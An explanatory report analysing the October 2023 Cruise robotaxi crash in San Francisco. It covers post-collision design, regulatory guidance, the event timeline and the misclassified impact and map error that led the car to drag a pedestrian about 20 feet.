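# What a robotaxi does after a collision, and why the hazard was missed

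## What does a driverless car have to decide after a crash?

In a driverless car, an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect the surroundings. Software then estimates where other people and vehicles are, predicts where they will go next, and steers, brakes and signals accordingly. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries passengers for a fare. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global ADS regulations in June 2026, requiring these systems to match or exceed a competent human driver.

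Competent driving includes responding well after a crash. The post-collision phase runs from first contact until the people on the scene are safe and someone has cleared the vehicle to move. During this phase, the vehicle can cause secondary harm, which is injury or damage caused by the response to the crash rather than by the crash itself.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary based in San Francisco, developed and operated robotaxis. California had allowed it to run them and charge for rides without a safety driver, an employee who sits in the car ready to take over. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. The Cruise car stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath while trying to pull over.

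Vulnerable road users are people on the road outside a motor vehicle, such as pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders. Judging by Self Drive News' *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium Launches Best Practice for Interactions*, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, includes in this group essentially any human road user who is not in a vehicle. These people need particular attention after a collision because a person a car has knocked down may be lying on the ground close to its wheels.

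### What a human driver does

A conscientious driver who hits something notices the impact, stops, looks to see what or whom the car has hit, helps anyone who is hurt, calls the emergency services, and stays. The law requires several of these steps. They are the natural standard for judging a driverless car, even though not every human driver follows them. The driver who first hit the pedestrian in San Francisco fled. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) quotes the engineering firm Exponent, which conceded in its root-cause analysis of the Cruise crash that an alert and attentive human driver would have realized that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without finding out more.

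In a car with no driver, each of the six tasks happens only if engineers build it into the vehicle or the company assigns it to someone. A driver notices a collision by feeling and hearing the thump and connecting it with the person who was in front of the hood a second earlier. An ADS needs software that detects a collision from the sensor readings and then makes an impact classification, a judgment of what the car hit, on which side, and how severely. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company filed a month after the crash, describes a "Collision Detection Subsystem" that was responsible for both detecting the collision and choosing what the car did next.

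Every automated driving system can brake, but after stopping it proceeds to the next step of its program unless its designers have written a condition that prevents it. A human driver who has just felt a thump does not normally set off again without a reason.

Looking is harder to replace, because a driver can get out, walk round the car and crouch down, while an ADS has only the sensors mounted on the vehicle. The car's body blocks their view of some of the ground beside and beneath it. Koopman lists this blind area as one reason the Cruise software misjudged the situation both before and after the impact.

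An ADS cannot put pressure on a wound, so other people have to come to help. Cruise had divided this work among contractors. A remote center in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away, could connect to the cars, while support specialists in San Francisco went out to them. By Koopman's timeline, the specialists reached the scene 10 to 15 minutes after the impact. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the city's dispatchers, but a bystander did about two minutes after the impact.

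To stay at the scene of a crash, a driverless car needs a lock that prevents it from moving and a rule about who may release that lock. In San Francisco, emergency responders had to use the car's voice link to ask remote staff to keep it in place while they freed the woman.

### The working vocabulary

Designers have long planned for cases in which an ADS cannot or should not continue driving. The vehicle then goes to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. For instance, a robotaxi that loses a sensor in heavy rain might slow down, find a space at the curb and stop there. It may first enter a degraded state, in which it drives with reduced ability, such as a lower top speed. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the 2017 guidance from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, says the minimal risk condition may vary with the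 failure but should preferably be a stop outside an active lane of traffic.

Koopman points out that the word "minimal" overstates what the standard that defines the term requires, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. Drafters of the UN rules have lately moved toward more modest wording. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* lists a change in one table from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

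This idea is also difficult to apply to collisions. NHTSA asked that an automated driving system be able to detect when it has malfunctioned, when it is in a degraded state, and when it is outside its operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for (for example, certain streets below a certain speed). A car that has just run over someone on a dry street at 19 miles an hour may be in none of these situations. Its equipment works and the street is on its map, but a person outside the car is in danger.

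In remote assistance, staff at a distance can see the vehicle's data and advise it or talk to people nearby, but they do not drive it continuously. If fire hoses block a street, for example, a remote assistant might approve a way around them. NHTSA's 2017 guidance recommended that a remote dispatcher, where a company has one, be able to know the status of the automated driving system at all times. A dispatcher could know that status without knowing where an injured person is, and Cruise had nobody supervising each car remotely in real time.

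Before release, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system can cause harm, to set safety requirements. An analyst might ask what happens if the car brakes hard for a plastic bag on a fast road, conclude that the vehicle behind could rear-end the car, and write a requirement that limits false alarms. The same method can be applied to the seconds after an impact, but only if analysts include them in the search.

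The search has to extend beyond breakdowns to functional insufficiencies, where nothing is broken but the design or its performance is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera may capture a perfect image of a person lying in the road, but the software may reliably recognize people only when they are standing. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise crash, and Koopman takes that finding as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies. Cruise's description of the defect fits the term, since it said the issue could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

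A safety case gathers the results into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A claim might be that the car will not move after a collision while a person is touching it. The argument would cover the sensors and rules that keep the car still, and the evidence would include tests with dummies in awkward positions, including under the car.

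### Stop or move

A car that stays in a traffic lane after a collision can block an ambulance, and other drivers may hit it or anyone kneeling beside it to help. NHTSA's *Characterization ADS Performance Pre Crash Movement and Crash Type Using SGO Data*, which covers 2021 to 2025, lists rear-end, angle and sideswipe crashes while stopped or slowing as the most frequent type with an ADS engaged. This is evidence that a stopped or slowing car is exposed to other traffic, but it does not show how often a second collision follows a first, because the finding is not limited to cars that had already crashed.

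Cruise's cars had congested San Francisco's streets and got in the way of emergency crews, and the city had complained loudly. Koopman speculates that this criticism may have influenced the design decisions that led the car to clear the lane so readily.

Moving after a crash is also dangerous, because the car can injure someone its sensors do not detect. If a person is under the chassis or against a wheel, driving even a few feet at low speed may hurt them more than the first impact did.

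The ADS needs almost no information to stay put, but to move safely it has to establish that nobody is in front of the vehicle, beside it or beneath it, which is unusually hard after a collision with a pedestrian. This is a strong reason to stay, but it does not settle every case. For example, a car that comes to rest on a railway crossing cannot wait there for advice.

Cruise said in its recall filing that after a collision its cars would in many cases pull over out of traffic and in others stop and remain stationary. In a pullover maneuver, the car drives on after the triggering event and stops at the edge of the road. Cruise called the other response an emergency stop in its collision protocol. The software chose between them based on the other road users involved, the location of the impact on the car, and the perceived severity. Cruise said the aim was to minimize "safety risks and other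 disruption", so the choice took into account both the injured person and the blocked lane. The choice also depended on how the software classified the impact. If it mistook a person in front of the car for a glancing contact at the side, it could select a response suited to a different crash.

### The federal guidance of 2016 and 2017

Post-crash behavior was already a known subject when Cruise put its cars on the road. In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation published NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, guidance for what it then called highly automated vehicles. In a three-sentence element on "Post-Crash Behavior", NHTSA asked manufacturers for a documented process for testing and validating how a vehicle returns to service after a crash. The agency advised against automated operation with damaged sensors or damaged critical safety controls, and wanted a vehicle with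 a diagnosed problem to remain in a minimal risk condition until it was serviced.

The element is about repair and does not mention moving the vehicle off the road or a person near or under it. A summary in the US Department of Transportation's *DOT AV Policy* describes it more broadly, as a process for how the vehicle should perform after a crash and how automation can resume, but the element itself covers only how automation can resume. Elsewhere in the policy, NHTSA gave 28 examples of driving skills, from merging to roundabouts. They include moving out of the travel lane and parking, for instance on the shoulder "for Minimal Risk", and responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. The list has no entry for a person the car itself has struck.

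A year later, in 2017, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced that policy and changed the element on post-crash behavior. NHTSA advised companies to consider how to return the ADS to a safe state immediately after a crash. Its examples were shutting off the fuel pump, removing motive power, disengaging electrical power, and moving the vehicle "to a safe position off the roadway (or safest place available)". The element still did not mention the person, though it did recommend sharing data with an operations center or similar service, where one exists, to help reduce the harm from the crash.

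Two of those examples cannot apply at once, because a car without motive power cannot drive itself to the shoulder. NHTSA made the choice depend on the severity of the crash. It did not explain how an ADS should measure severity, or whether severity means damage to the car or injury to somebody outside it.

The agency's 2017 guidance expects an ADS to detect and respond to pedestrians, and its safety design considerations include collisions that the system's own actions could cause. From these points, a careful analyst could have identified the danger of a car pulling over with a person trapped underneath. But the section on hazards works from pre-crash scenarios, and the section on validation calls for tests of normal operation, crash avoidance and fallback, without mentioning behavior after an impact. The guidance was also voluntary. A company could follow it closely and still build a car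 that left the lane after a collision, without ever considering whether someone might be underneath.

The industry's more detailed guidance came after the San Francisco crash. In March, AVSC (2025) published a 21-page best practice on how driverless vehicles should behave immediately after a crash. It divides a crash into five stages and treats further injuries and secondary crashes as harms the vehicle's behavior can mitigate. In December, AVSC (2025) published a taxonomy of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped. International guidance is still being revised. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal to clarify an exception for when the vehicle needs to move before anyone can verify that its ADS still works.

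## What happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023?

Almost everything the public knows about the seconds around the crash comes from one document that Cruise filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses paid rides (Cruise, 2024). The main part is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise dealt with regulators afterward. The reconstruction of the crash is in the appendix, Exponent's root-cause analysis dated 12 December 2023.

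### Who wrote the account

Cruise hired both firms. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors jointly and was asked to establish what Cruise had told government officials. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They did not interview any regulators, and they could not reach several contractors who had been at the scene or connected to the car remotely, or could not persuade them to be interviewed. They left the assessment of the cars' safety to people with engineering expertise.

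Exponent's engineers inspected the car, reviewed its recordings frame by frame in Cruise's viewing software, and questioned Cruise's engineers. They relied on data from Cruise and said they could not guarantee that it was accurate or complete. They also lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of Cruise's software. Their scope excluded a review of Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology, so they did not examine how the company had searched for hazards before release.

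In a blog post, Cruise said that Exponent's causal findings were consistent with its own internal analysis. Exponent had read that analysis during its work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two investigations had been separate.

Cruise published Exponent's report with heavy redactions. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Smith (2024) described Exponent as known for working with defendants and complained that Cruise had concealed even the number of exterior camera views the car could record. The deletions in two sections, one on the collision and one on the car's response to it, matter more to anyone trying to check the findings. Cruise removed even the titles of those sections.

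In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) presumes that a law firm paid by Cruise would settle ambiguities in Cruise's favor, but he considers the basic facts accurate enough to learn from. That seems a fair way to read both reports. The times and speeds come from recorded data, and some are unflattering to Cruise. Statements about what a reasonable driver could have done deserve more suspicion, because they depend on assumptions that the two firms or their client chose.

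### From first detection to final stop

At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car was waiting at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, which becomes 5th Street after it crosses Market Street. The car was a modified Chevrolet Bolt named Panini, with no passengers. It was in the right-hand of two southbound lanes, and a Nissan Sentra with a human driver was beside it in the left lane. Technicians had dealt with a calibration request from one of the Cruise car's front cameras that morning, but Exponent found no sign that the calibration issue contributed to the crash.

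The Cruise car's lidar had detected the pedestrian as the car approached the light. She crossed Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and waited at the corner. After the light turned green for the two cars, she stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, again against the signal, and walked from the cars' right to their left. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Video shows her waving or signaling, possibly to the oncoming drivers. She did not appear to look toward the Nissan.

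The Nissan hit her without braking. She went onto its hood and then its roof, and stayed in contact with it for about 1.7 seconds while it swerved left across the centerline and then back to the right. She then fell into the path of the Cruise car, which was about one car length behind the Nissan.

Time zero in the table is when the Cruise car first made contact with the pedestrian. The figures come from Exponent, except the two speeds given for when she was in the Cruise car's lane, which Koopman read from Exponent's graph.

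| Time (seconds) | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Lidar detects the pedestrian and tracking begins | Slowing for the red light |
| −26.9 | Cruise car stops at the light | 0 |
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the far crosswalk | About 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15.0 |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
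| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | ADS sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 |
| 0 | Front bumper touches her | 18.6 |
| +0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | — |
| +1.78 | Car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | Car moves again, dragging her | Rises to a peak of 7.7 |
| +5.8 | ADS enters a degraded state and begins to stop the car | — |
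| +8.8 | Car comes to final rest after dragging her about 20 feet | 0 |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The car then began a pullover maneuver because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and remote staff had no time to intervene. Quinn Emanuel recounts that Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet. Its programming allowed it to keep looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block. The car stopped early because the woman's body was resisting its motion and the software detected a mismatch between the wheel speeds, though it did not identify a person as the cause.

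The published record is inconsistent about when the Nissan's brake lights came on. According to Exponent's summary, they came on about 0.1 seconds after the Nissan struck the pedestrian. According to the detailed video analysis, they came on about 0.1 seconds after she separated from the car, at −1.07 seconds. The later time is more credible because it comes with a matching video frame. It means a driver in the Cruise car's position would have had no brake lights to react to for most of the time between the two collisions.

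The accounts also differ on where she was when the Cruise car hit her. Koopman writes that she was first on its hood and then fell under the wheel. He draws on Cruise's interview notes, in which a remote operator recalled seeing her flung onto the hood. According to Exponent, she landed face down in the lane, with one leg raised, before the car hit her. Exponent's version seems better supported because it is based on the recordings, whereas Cruise took the interview notes more than a week after the crash and Quinn Emanuel was never able to verify them.

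In 2024 Cruise accepted an agreement that deferred prosecution for submitting a false report about the crash. The agreement confirms the broad order of events. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, it puts the length of the drag at "over 20 feet".

### Could the Cruise car have avoided hitting her?

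Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brake system, the ADS had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. At that moment she was just landing in the lane, and the car was 21.5 feet from the point of contact. The ADS requested braking about half a second later. The car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her, and most of the braking happened after impact.

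The −0.78 second figure is a physical limit. To meet it, the software would have had to recognize the danger and order full braking the instant she landed. Koopman argues that even a slightly earlier response would probably have reduced the harm, though he accepts that readers may consider some delay unavoidable in a real system. Exponent agrees that braking between −0.78 and −0.25 seconds could have made the first impact less severe, but it did not estimate by how much. A quicker trigger may, however, cause more "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there.

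Exponent used a different standard for human drivers, based on published research on how long people need to notice a hazard, decide what to do and begin to respond. For an unexpected hazard at night, the range was 2.0 to 3.0 seconds, and braking to a halt from the car's speed would take another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, and the Cruise car hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would likely have hit her too.

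Adding the two times makes the task look somewhat harder than it was, because a braking car takes longer to reach a given point than a car that keeps its speed. Exponent's own braking deadline is a better comparison. A driver who reacted 2.0 seconds after the Nissan's impact would have braked at −0.9 seconds, just early enough to stop, while one who needed 3.0 seconds would have hit her before braking. Exponent's "likely" is therefore reasonable for most of its range of reaction times, but the quickest drivers might have avoided her if they had understood at once what was happening in the next lane.

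Many human drivers would not have understood at once what was happening. Exponent mentions glare, the windshield pillar blocking the view, and how unexpected the event was. Glare and the pillar do little to excuse the Cruise car, which was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately before they collided. By −4.8 seconds, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the car's own route, but not whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other.

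Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor, but also concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's braking calculation, which put the deadline about 2.1 seconds after that impact. An ADS that treated a person being struck in the next lane as a reason to brake could have met that deadline without superhuman reactions.

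### The argument from earlier caution

Koopman's timeline begins when the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk, almost eight seconds before the Cruise car hit her. She was in the car's lane for 2.6 seconds, while the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. The software had predicted that she would be out of the way when the car arrived. She did leave the lane, but the acceleration gave the car less time to respond when she came back.

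If the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, and everything else had happened the same way, it would have been about 43 feet from the point of contact when she landed, instead of 21.5. It could then have stopped with room to spare, even with the same half-second delay before braking. This is a rough estimate from published speeds, made with hindsight, but it suggests that a modest amount of caution would have helped more than a faster braking response.

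Koopman also argues that the acceleration may have broken the law. Under California's Vehicle Code, a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must exercise all due care. He emphasizes the requirement to "reduce the speed of the vehicle", which he thinks seems to apply whatever the traffic signal shows. But the same sentence allows the driver to take any other action necessary to safeguard the pedestrian instead. Someone defending Cruise could reply that the pedestrian was about to clear the lane, and that the car moved slightly to the right after she had passed. Quinn Emanuel reports that the police cited both the Nissan driver and the pedestrian, and considered the driver "most at fault".

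Cruise's staff thought the sequence was too strange to plan for. Koopman quotes the phrase "insane hypothetical" from their discussions, which Quinn Emanuel recorded. He answers that it is quite foreseeable for people to be hit and thrown into other lanes. It is already dangerous when a pedestrian is stranded in front of a moving car a few feet from the robotaxi's lane, so a designer can see a reason to slow down without predicting where the person will land.

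Much of the disagreement between Exponent and Koopman comes from the different standards they use. Exponent compares the Cruise car with an ordinary human driver who is already traveling at about 18 mph when the emergency begins. Koopman asks what a careful, law-abiding driver would have done before the emergency, and he also holds the car to the industry's promise of superior sensors and reactions. He accuses Exponent of switching standards by treating the car as a highly capable robot when it accelerates toward a pedestrian but comparing it with a human when it fails to stop.

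Once the Nissan had struck the pedestrian, many human drivers in the Cruise car's place would have hit her too. But the collision may still have been avoidable, because the car's speed and its failure to anticipate the danger contributed to it.

Cruise nonetheless said in its blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her", which is stronger than anything Exponent concluded. Federal investigators at NHTSA examined whether Cruise's cars exercised appropriate caution around pedestrians. Their closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers five collisions with pedestrians and says that in each one the car "took avoiding action but was unable to avoid a collision". In San Francisco, the avoiding action was braking and steering that began a quarter of a second before impact. NHTSA closed the investigation after Cruise had recalled the software and left the robotaxi business. The recall dealt with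 what the cars did after a collision, so the agency never ruled publicly on whether this car should have slowed down earlier.

### Which injuries did the dragging cause?

Two vehicles hit the woman, and one of them ran over her and dragged her. The Cruise car then came to rest with its left rear tire on her legs.

CBS News' *Cruise defends safety record after woman pinned under self-driving taxi* reported that she was in critical condition in the hospital after firefighters freed her. Another CBS News story reported that rescuers lifted the car and used the jaws of life, a powered rescue tool, and that she had multiple traumatic injuries. CBS News did not specify in either story which event caused which injuries. In its statement, Cruise attributed serious injury to "this sequence of events".

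The best public evidence that the dragging itself hurt her comes from a contractor who photographed the scene for Cruise. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had seen blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and his photographs showed a trail of blood along the car's path. Being dragged under a car would plausibly leave such a trail.

The trail cannot be divided neatly between the two movements, because some of the scraping could have happened during the initial collision. The car took 1.78 seconds to stop after first contact, and if it slowed at an even rate, it traveled about 24 feet in that time. Koopman believes the pedestrian was largely under the car for much of this first movement. The spot the contractor described may also lie before the point where the car first stopped, since two lengths of a small hatchback is more than 20 feet.

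When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it said that the pullover maneuver had increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" it. Koopman goes further and writes that the maneuver undoubtedly led to a severe increase in injury. The physical evidence makes this very likely, but he cites no medical findings showing how large the increase was.

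If the car had stayed where it first stopped, the woman would still have been hit by two vehicles, run over by a wheel and trapped, but she would not have been dragged a further 20 feet or ended up with the rear tire on her legs. She survived. Koopman cites press reports that she was to receive a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, but that sum does not separate the harm of the first impact from that of the dragging.

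## Why did the Cruise car move again after it had stopped?

The car moved again because its software had labeled a frontal collision as a side impact. Under Cruise's collision protocol, that label led to a pullover maneuver instead of an emergency stop. A map error then kept the software from accepting the car's current position as a place to pull over. These findings, from Exponent's root-cause analysis, explain the sequence of events well, but they don't settle whether Cruise should have let its cars move on their own after any collision that might have involved a person.

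### How the protocol chose a response

The protocol's first step was to detect that something had touched the car. According to Exponent, the collision detection system combined several streams of data and compared them with a threshold that varied. When the data exceeded the threshold, the system declared a potential collision and estimated its severity.

Cruise ranked the severity of a collision by how likely it was to injure someone, with a lower number meaning a greater risk. This is the reverse of the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale on which a higher number means a worse injury.

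The system used several variables to estimate severity and choose a stopping maneuver. Cruise redacted some of them, but the published text names the type of object and the location of the impact. The system estimated whether the object had touched the front, rear, left side or right side of the car. It sorted objects into only two categories, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and one for vulnerable road users and small objects. A pedestrian and a traffic cone would therefore have been in the same category. Anything the software could not classify also went into the category for vulnerable road users.

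The maneuver then depended on the estimated severity. A more severe collision called for an emergency stop, and a less severe one could call for a pullover. Cruise redacted the three tables in this part of the analysis, along with their titles, so outsiders cannot check whether any speed was high enough for a side impact with a person to trigger an emergency stop, or what that speed was.

The protocol cautiously treated every unknown object as a possible person, so the software's failure to keep recognizing the woman as a pedestrian does not explain why the car dragged her. The software last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before impact. If it had still recognized her as a pedestrian when the bumper touched her, the protocol would have put her in the same category as an unknown object. Exponent concludes that the intermittent classification did not contribute to what the car did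 after the collision.

That conclusion holds for what the car had hit. But the error that mattered was that the software had also lost track of where the pedestrian was.

### How a frontal collision became a side impact

An ADS tracks an object by linking detections of it over time to estimate its position and motion. Cruise's collision detection system looked up the tracks from immediately before the impact to work out which part of the car had been hit. Those tracks depended on lidar.

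The woman was lying close to the front bumper, where the car's body blocked most of the lidars' view. The lidars could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out toward the next lane. The detections were too inconsistent for the system to track her accurately, and the position it used put her beside the car, so it recorded a side impact.

The direction of the leg may have made this mistake more likely, but Exponent does not claim this. It attributes the wrong position to the lack of consistent detections.

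The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes early answers that Cruise had prepared for reporters, including a claim that the car "detected the pedestrian at all times". That claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding that both classification and tracking had become intermittent.

Another part of the software had better information about her position. By Koopman's timeline, about 0.41 seconds before impact, a collision checker predicted that the car was about to hit "occupied space", meaning something solid that the software could not identify. Exponent confirms that this space was in front of the car and that the car braked and steered in response. Even so, the ADS recorded a collision at the side less than half a second later.

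Comparing these two results could have exposed the contradiction. Assuming a frontal impact would then have been the cautious choice, since that led to the safer response. The published findings do not explain why the collision detection system relied on the track, or whether it could have used the occupied space.

The left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after the first contact and set off the anti-lock brakes. The car then took another second and a half to stop. None of this later evidence changed the impact label, perhaps because, according to Exponent, the system determined the location of the impact from tracks recorded before it happened.

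The car's wide-angle left camera also had her feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the final stop. The ADS briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but never classified or tracked them. Koopman suspects that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a vehicle.

The next morning, Gil West, then Cruise's chief operating officer, summarized the error in a message as "low collision and looking for pull over before e-stop hit", as transcribed in Luu's published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. West presumably meant low severity, which fits Exponent's finding that the side-impact label led to a less severe collision response.

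### The wrong lane edge on the map

Cruise's version of the pullover, the "outermost lane stop", required the car to finish in the lane farthest from the center of the road.

The car was already in that lane. When the car first stopped, the Nissan was on its left and a bike lane behind a row of flexible posts was on its right. It had no other traffic lane to move into.

The software did not register this because the car's semantic map, a stored map that labels the parts of a street, such as lanes, crosswalks and curbs, had the wrong label for the outer edge of the lane. The ADS therefore rejected the car's position as a stopping place and drove on to find another one.

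Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor. Cruise accepted this in its blog post but added that the error was "not a leading cause". Koopman concludes more broadly that map errors are inevitable and that a car that moves after a collision has to be safe despite them. A city can repaint a street or move a row of posts overnight, so errors of this kind are normal for a robotaxi.

### What ended the movement

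The car stopped dragging the woman because her body interfered with its wheels. The traction control system, which limits wheelspin, recorded resistance to the car's motion 3.8 seconds after first contact. Koopman estimates from Exponent's graph that the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph, although the car never went faster than 7.7 mph during the pullover.

The left rear wheel was also turning at a different rate from the others. The difference built up until, at 5.8 seconds, the ADS entered a degraded state and began to stop the car. It came to rest three seconds later.

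According to Quinn Emanuel's timeline, quoted in The Autopian, the car's software reported a failed wheel speed sensor because the left rear wheel was "spinning on top of the pedestrian's leg". Several readers objected in the comments that the Chevrolet Bolt has front-wheel drive, so the motor could not have spun a rear wheel. It seems more likely that her leg slowed that wheel or held it still.

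The diagnosis was wrong on either version. Exponent found no sign that any sensor had failed. The wheel speeds really did differ because of the woman's body, and the software attributed the difference to broken equipment.

The car stopped after 20 feet partly by luck. If the pedestrian had been lying in a slightly different position, the wheels might have turned at similar speeds and the pullover would have continued. According to the timeline passage, the programmed limit was 100 feet, though the car might have found an acceptable stopping place sooner.

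The accounts also differ on how hard the car braked once it had entered the degraded state. Cruise had five such states, numbered by how much driving ability the car had lost:

- **DS1 and DS2:** the car could keep driving, with stricter limits in DS2 if needed.
- **DS3:** the car could still pull over to the side of the road.
- **DS4:** the car could slow gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as intersections.
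- **DS5:** the car could stop quickly in its lane.

Exponent writes that the degraded state caused "an immediate stop", which sounds like DS5. Koopman argues that it triggered a gradual stop, and he quotes the description of DS4. The timing supports him. The car braked at an average of 0.44 g during its first stop. At that rate, it could have stopped from 7.7 mph in about 0.8 seconds and 4.5 feet, but the second stop took three seconds.

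If Koopman is right, the mode that ended the dragging was designed to let a car with faulty equipment keep moving to a better place to stop. That makes sense for a broken sensor, but with a person under the car, every additional foot can cause injury. If the car had diagnosed a milder fault, it could have done even more harm, because in DS3 the car is supposed to pull over.

### Would a different design have kept the car still?

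We can test Exponent's root cause by changing one thing at a time and asking whether the car would still have moved. The table does this for the two errors Exponent identified and for two rules based on Koopman's criticisms.

| Change | Likely result on 2 October | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels the impact as frontal | Emergency stop, and the car stays where it is | Little, since Exponent blames the wrong label for the pullover |
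| The map has the correct lane edge | The car probably stays, because it is already in the outermost lane | Cruise redacted its criteria for allowable pullover areas |
| The car stays put after any contact with a possible person | The car stays where it is | The rule has to cover objects the software cannot identify |
| The car waits for remote confirmation | The car stays at least until someone answers | The remote assistant could approve the move by mistake |

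On Exponent's account, the car probably would not have moved again if either the impact label or the map had been correct. With the correct label, it would not have attempted a pullover, and with the correct map, it would probably have detected that the pullover was already complete.

There is still good reason to rank the incorrect impact label above the map error as a cause. A correct map would have kept the car still only because the collision happened in the outermost lane. Had it happened one lane to the left, an accurate map would have shown that the car still had a lane to cross, and the car would have set off with the woman underneath. A correct impact label would have prevented the movement in either lane.

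A rule to stay stopped after any contact with a possible person would have worked despite both errors, because the car would not have needed to know which side was hit or where the edge of the lane was. A rule that applied only to confirmed pedestrians might have failed, because the software had stopped classifying the woman as one shortly before impact. Cruise's protocol already treated unidentified objects as vulnerable road users, so the information needed for the broader rule was available.

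Waiting for remote confirmation would also have prevented the immediate restart. Koopman writes that the car asked for remote guidance but started the pullover without waiting for a reply. By his timeline, remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

A more recent Waymo crash shows one way a robotaxi can wait after a collision. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a student on foot and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The student got up and walked to the curb. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb. This case was easier than Cruise's because the injured student had visibly left the car's path. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash.

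### The misclassification or the policy?

According to Exponent, the root cause of the movement was that the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. This implies that the protocol would have worked if the car had classified the collision correctly. Koopman objects to the protocol itself, calling it "a problematic strategy" to program a car to move after any impact that might have involved a pedestrian.

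His objection is persuasive because the software, under its protocol, was already treating the unidentified object as a vulnerable road user. The car was therefore following a rule that allowed it to drive away from a collision with a presumed person without human approval. Somebody at Cruise had decided this was acceptable for side impacts.

After a side impact, a person may still be in the car's path. A cyclist who falls against a door can end up with an arm or a leg in front of a rear wheel. When a car steers toward the curb, its rear wheels follow a tighter path than its front wheels, so they pass over ground that was beside the car a moment earlier. A car that moves after a side impact could therefore run someone over even if it classified the collision correctly.

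Cruise still had reasons to distinguish between impacts. A car may brush a traffic cone with its side, or a passerby may slap its door. Because the protocol put cones and people in the same category, a strict rule against moving again would have left the car stopped in traffic after each such contact. Stranded robotaxis had already caused trouble in San Francisco.

Koopman accepts that clearing a lane quickly is desirable, but thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision. He would also require the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, to be unambiguous before the car moves. Cruise's car could not have met this demanding standard on 2 October because its software had just lost track of someone a few feet away.

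The two explanations partly answer different questions. Exponent looked for the point where the car stopped behaving as its designers intended, and that point was the wrong label. Exponent also reviewed Cruise's documents on why it chose its pullover criteria, but the public version leaves out what they said, so Cruise's reasons for allowing the maneuver after a side impact remain unknown.

For anyone designing another robotaxi, the policy matters more than the tracking error. Cruise made the car's movement depend on a single estimate, even though a person was very close to the car, which is when wrong labels are most likely. Better tracking would make wrong labels less common but could not eliminate them.

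Cruise's first proposals focused on detection. Quinn Emanuel reports that on the day after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a "hot fix", a rapid software change to help the cars detect pedestrians close by or underneath them. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

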